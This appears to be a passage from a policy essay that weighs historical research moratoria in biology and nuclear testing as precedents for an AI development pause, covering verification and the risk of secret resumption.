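Analysts can also choose cases, or parts of cases, that suit their arguments. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites Asilomar to show that careful rules need not hold back science. Scher and colleagues cite it as evidence that scientists may accept prohibitions on research, although the prohibition they propose would last far longer than the seven-month pause. Vermeer emphasises the agreement among researchers, which AI lacks. Each is right about part of the history, but none shows what would have happened without the pause.

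Analysts have similar freedom in drawing lessons from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews uses of the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. Researchers mostly treat its failure as a warning, especially against plans that lock in one country's lead. Yet some value it for widening the range of ideas that governments will consider. Herzog and Parson reduced this freedom by setting selection criteria in advance, but they included only moratoria that took effect, which excludes proposals that were ignored, such as the 2023 letter.

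### Does the record apply to AI?

The hopeful reading relies on the two groups of biologists who stopped work they could legally have continued, even though many of them had careers at stake. There are fewer leading AI companies than there were scientists in either group, and the companies' dependence on scarce chips could give governments some of the influence that NIH had through its grants. Monsanto's pledge also shows that a company may give up a product when public anger threatens the rest of its business.

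Rival states have also exercised restraint without a binding treaty. Herzog and Parson reported in 2016 that every nuclear-armed state except North Korea was observing a moratorium on nuclear tests, although the treaty banning them had not come into force. This moratorium is a better precedent for an AI agreement between the United States and China than anything in biotechnology. Its main weakness as a precedent is that distant sensors can detect a nuclear explosion, whereas nobody can yet detect a forbidden training run with similar confidence.

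A sceptic would first note that the biological halts required little. No company had to stop improving the product that brought in most of its revenue. The longest voluntary halt to work that scientists were ready to do was the flu researchers' pause, which lasted about a year. Many of the pauses proposed for AI would last longer.

In biology, halts often became easier to keep over time, because researchers bred weaker bacteria and reprogrammed cells reduced the need for cloned embryos. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes the opposite effect in AI. Even if both sides comply with a pause, their computing power keeps growing, so the longer the pause lasts, the sooner a country that secretly resumed work could surpass the most advanced existing AI. The paper examines whether, by the end of a proposed pause by the United States and China from 2035 to 2040, either country would still have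 time to respond to cheating.

A single breach may also do more harm in AI than in biology. He Jiankui's experiment put a few children at risk, but the wider ban survived it. AI Impacts points out that the danger from most earlier technologies grew with the number of people using them, whereas one sufficiently powerful AI system might threaten everyone. If so, a level of compliance that counted as success in biology would be inadequate for AI.

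These objections are strongest against a halt meant to last for years. They are weaker against a pause of a few months on specified training runs by companies that can check on one another. Such a pause would be much closer to what the biologists did in 1974.
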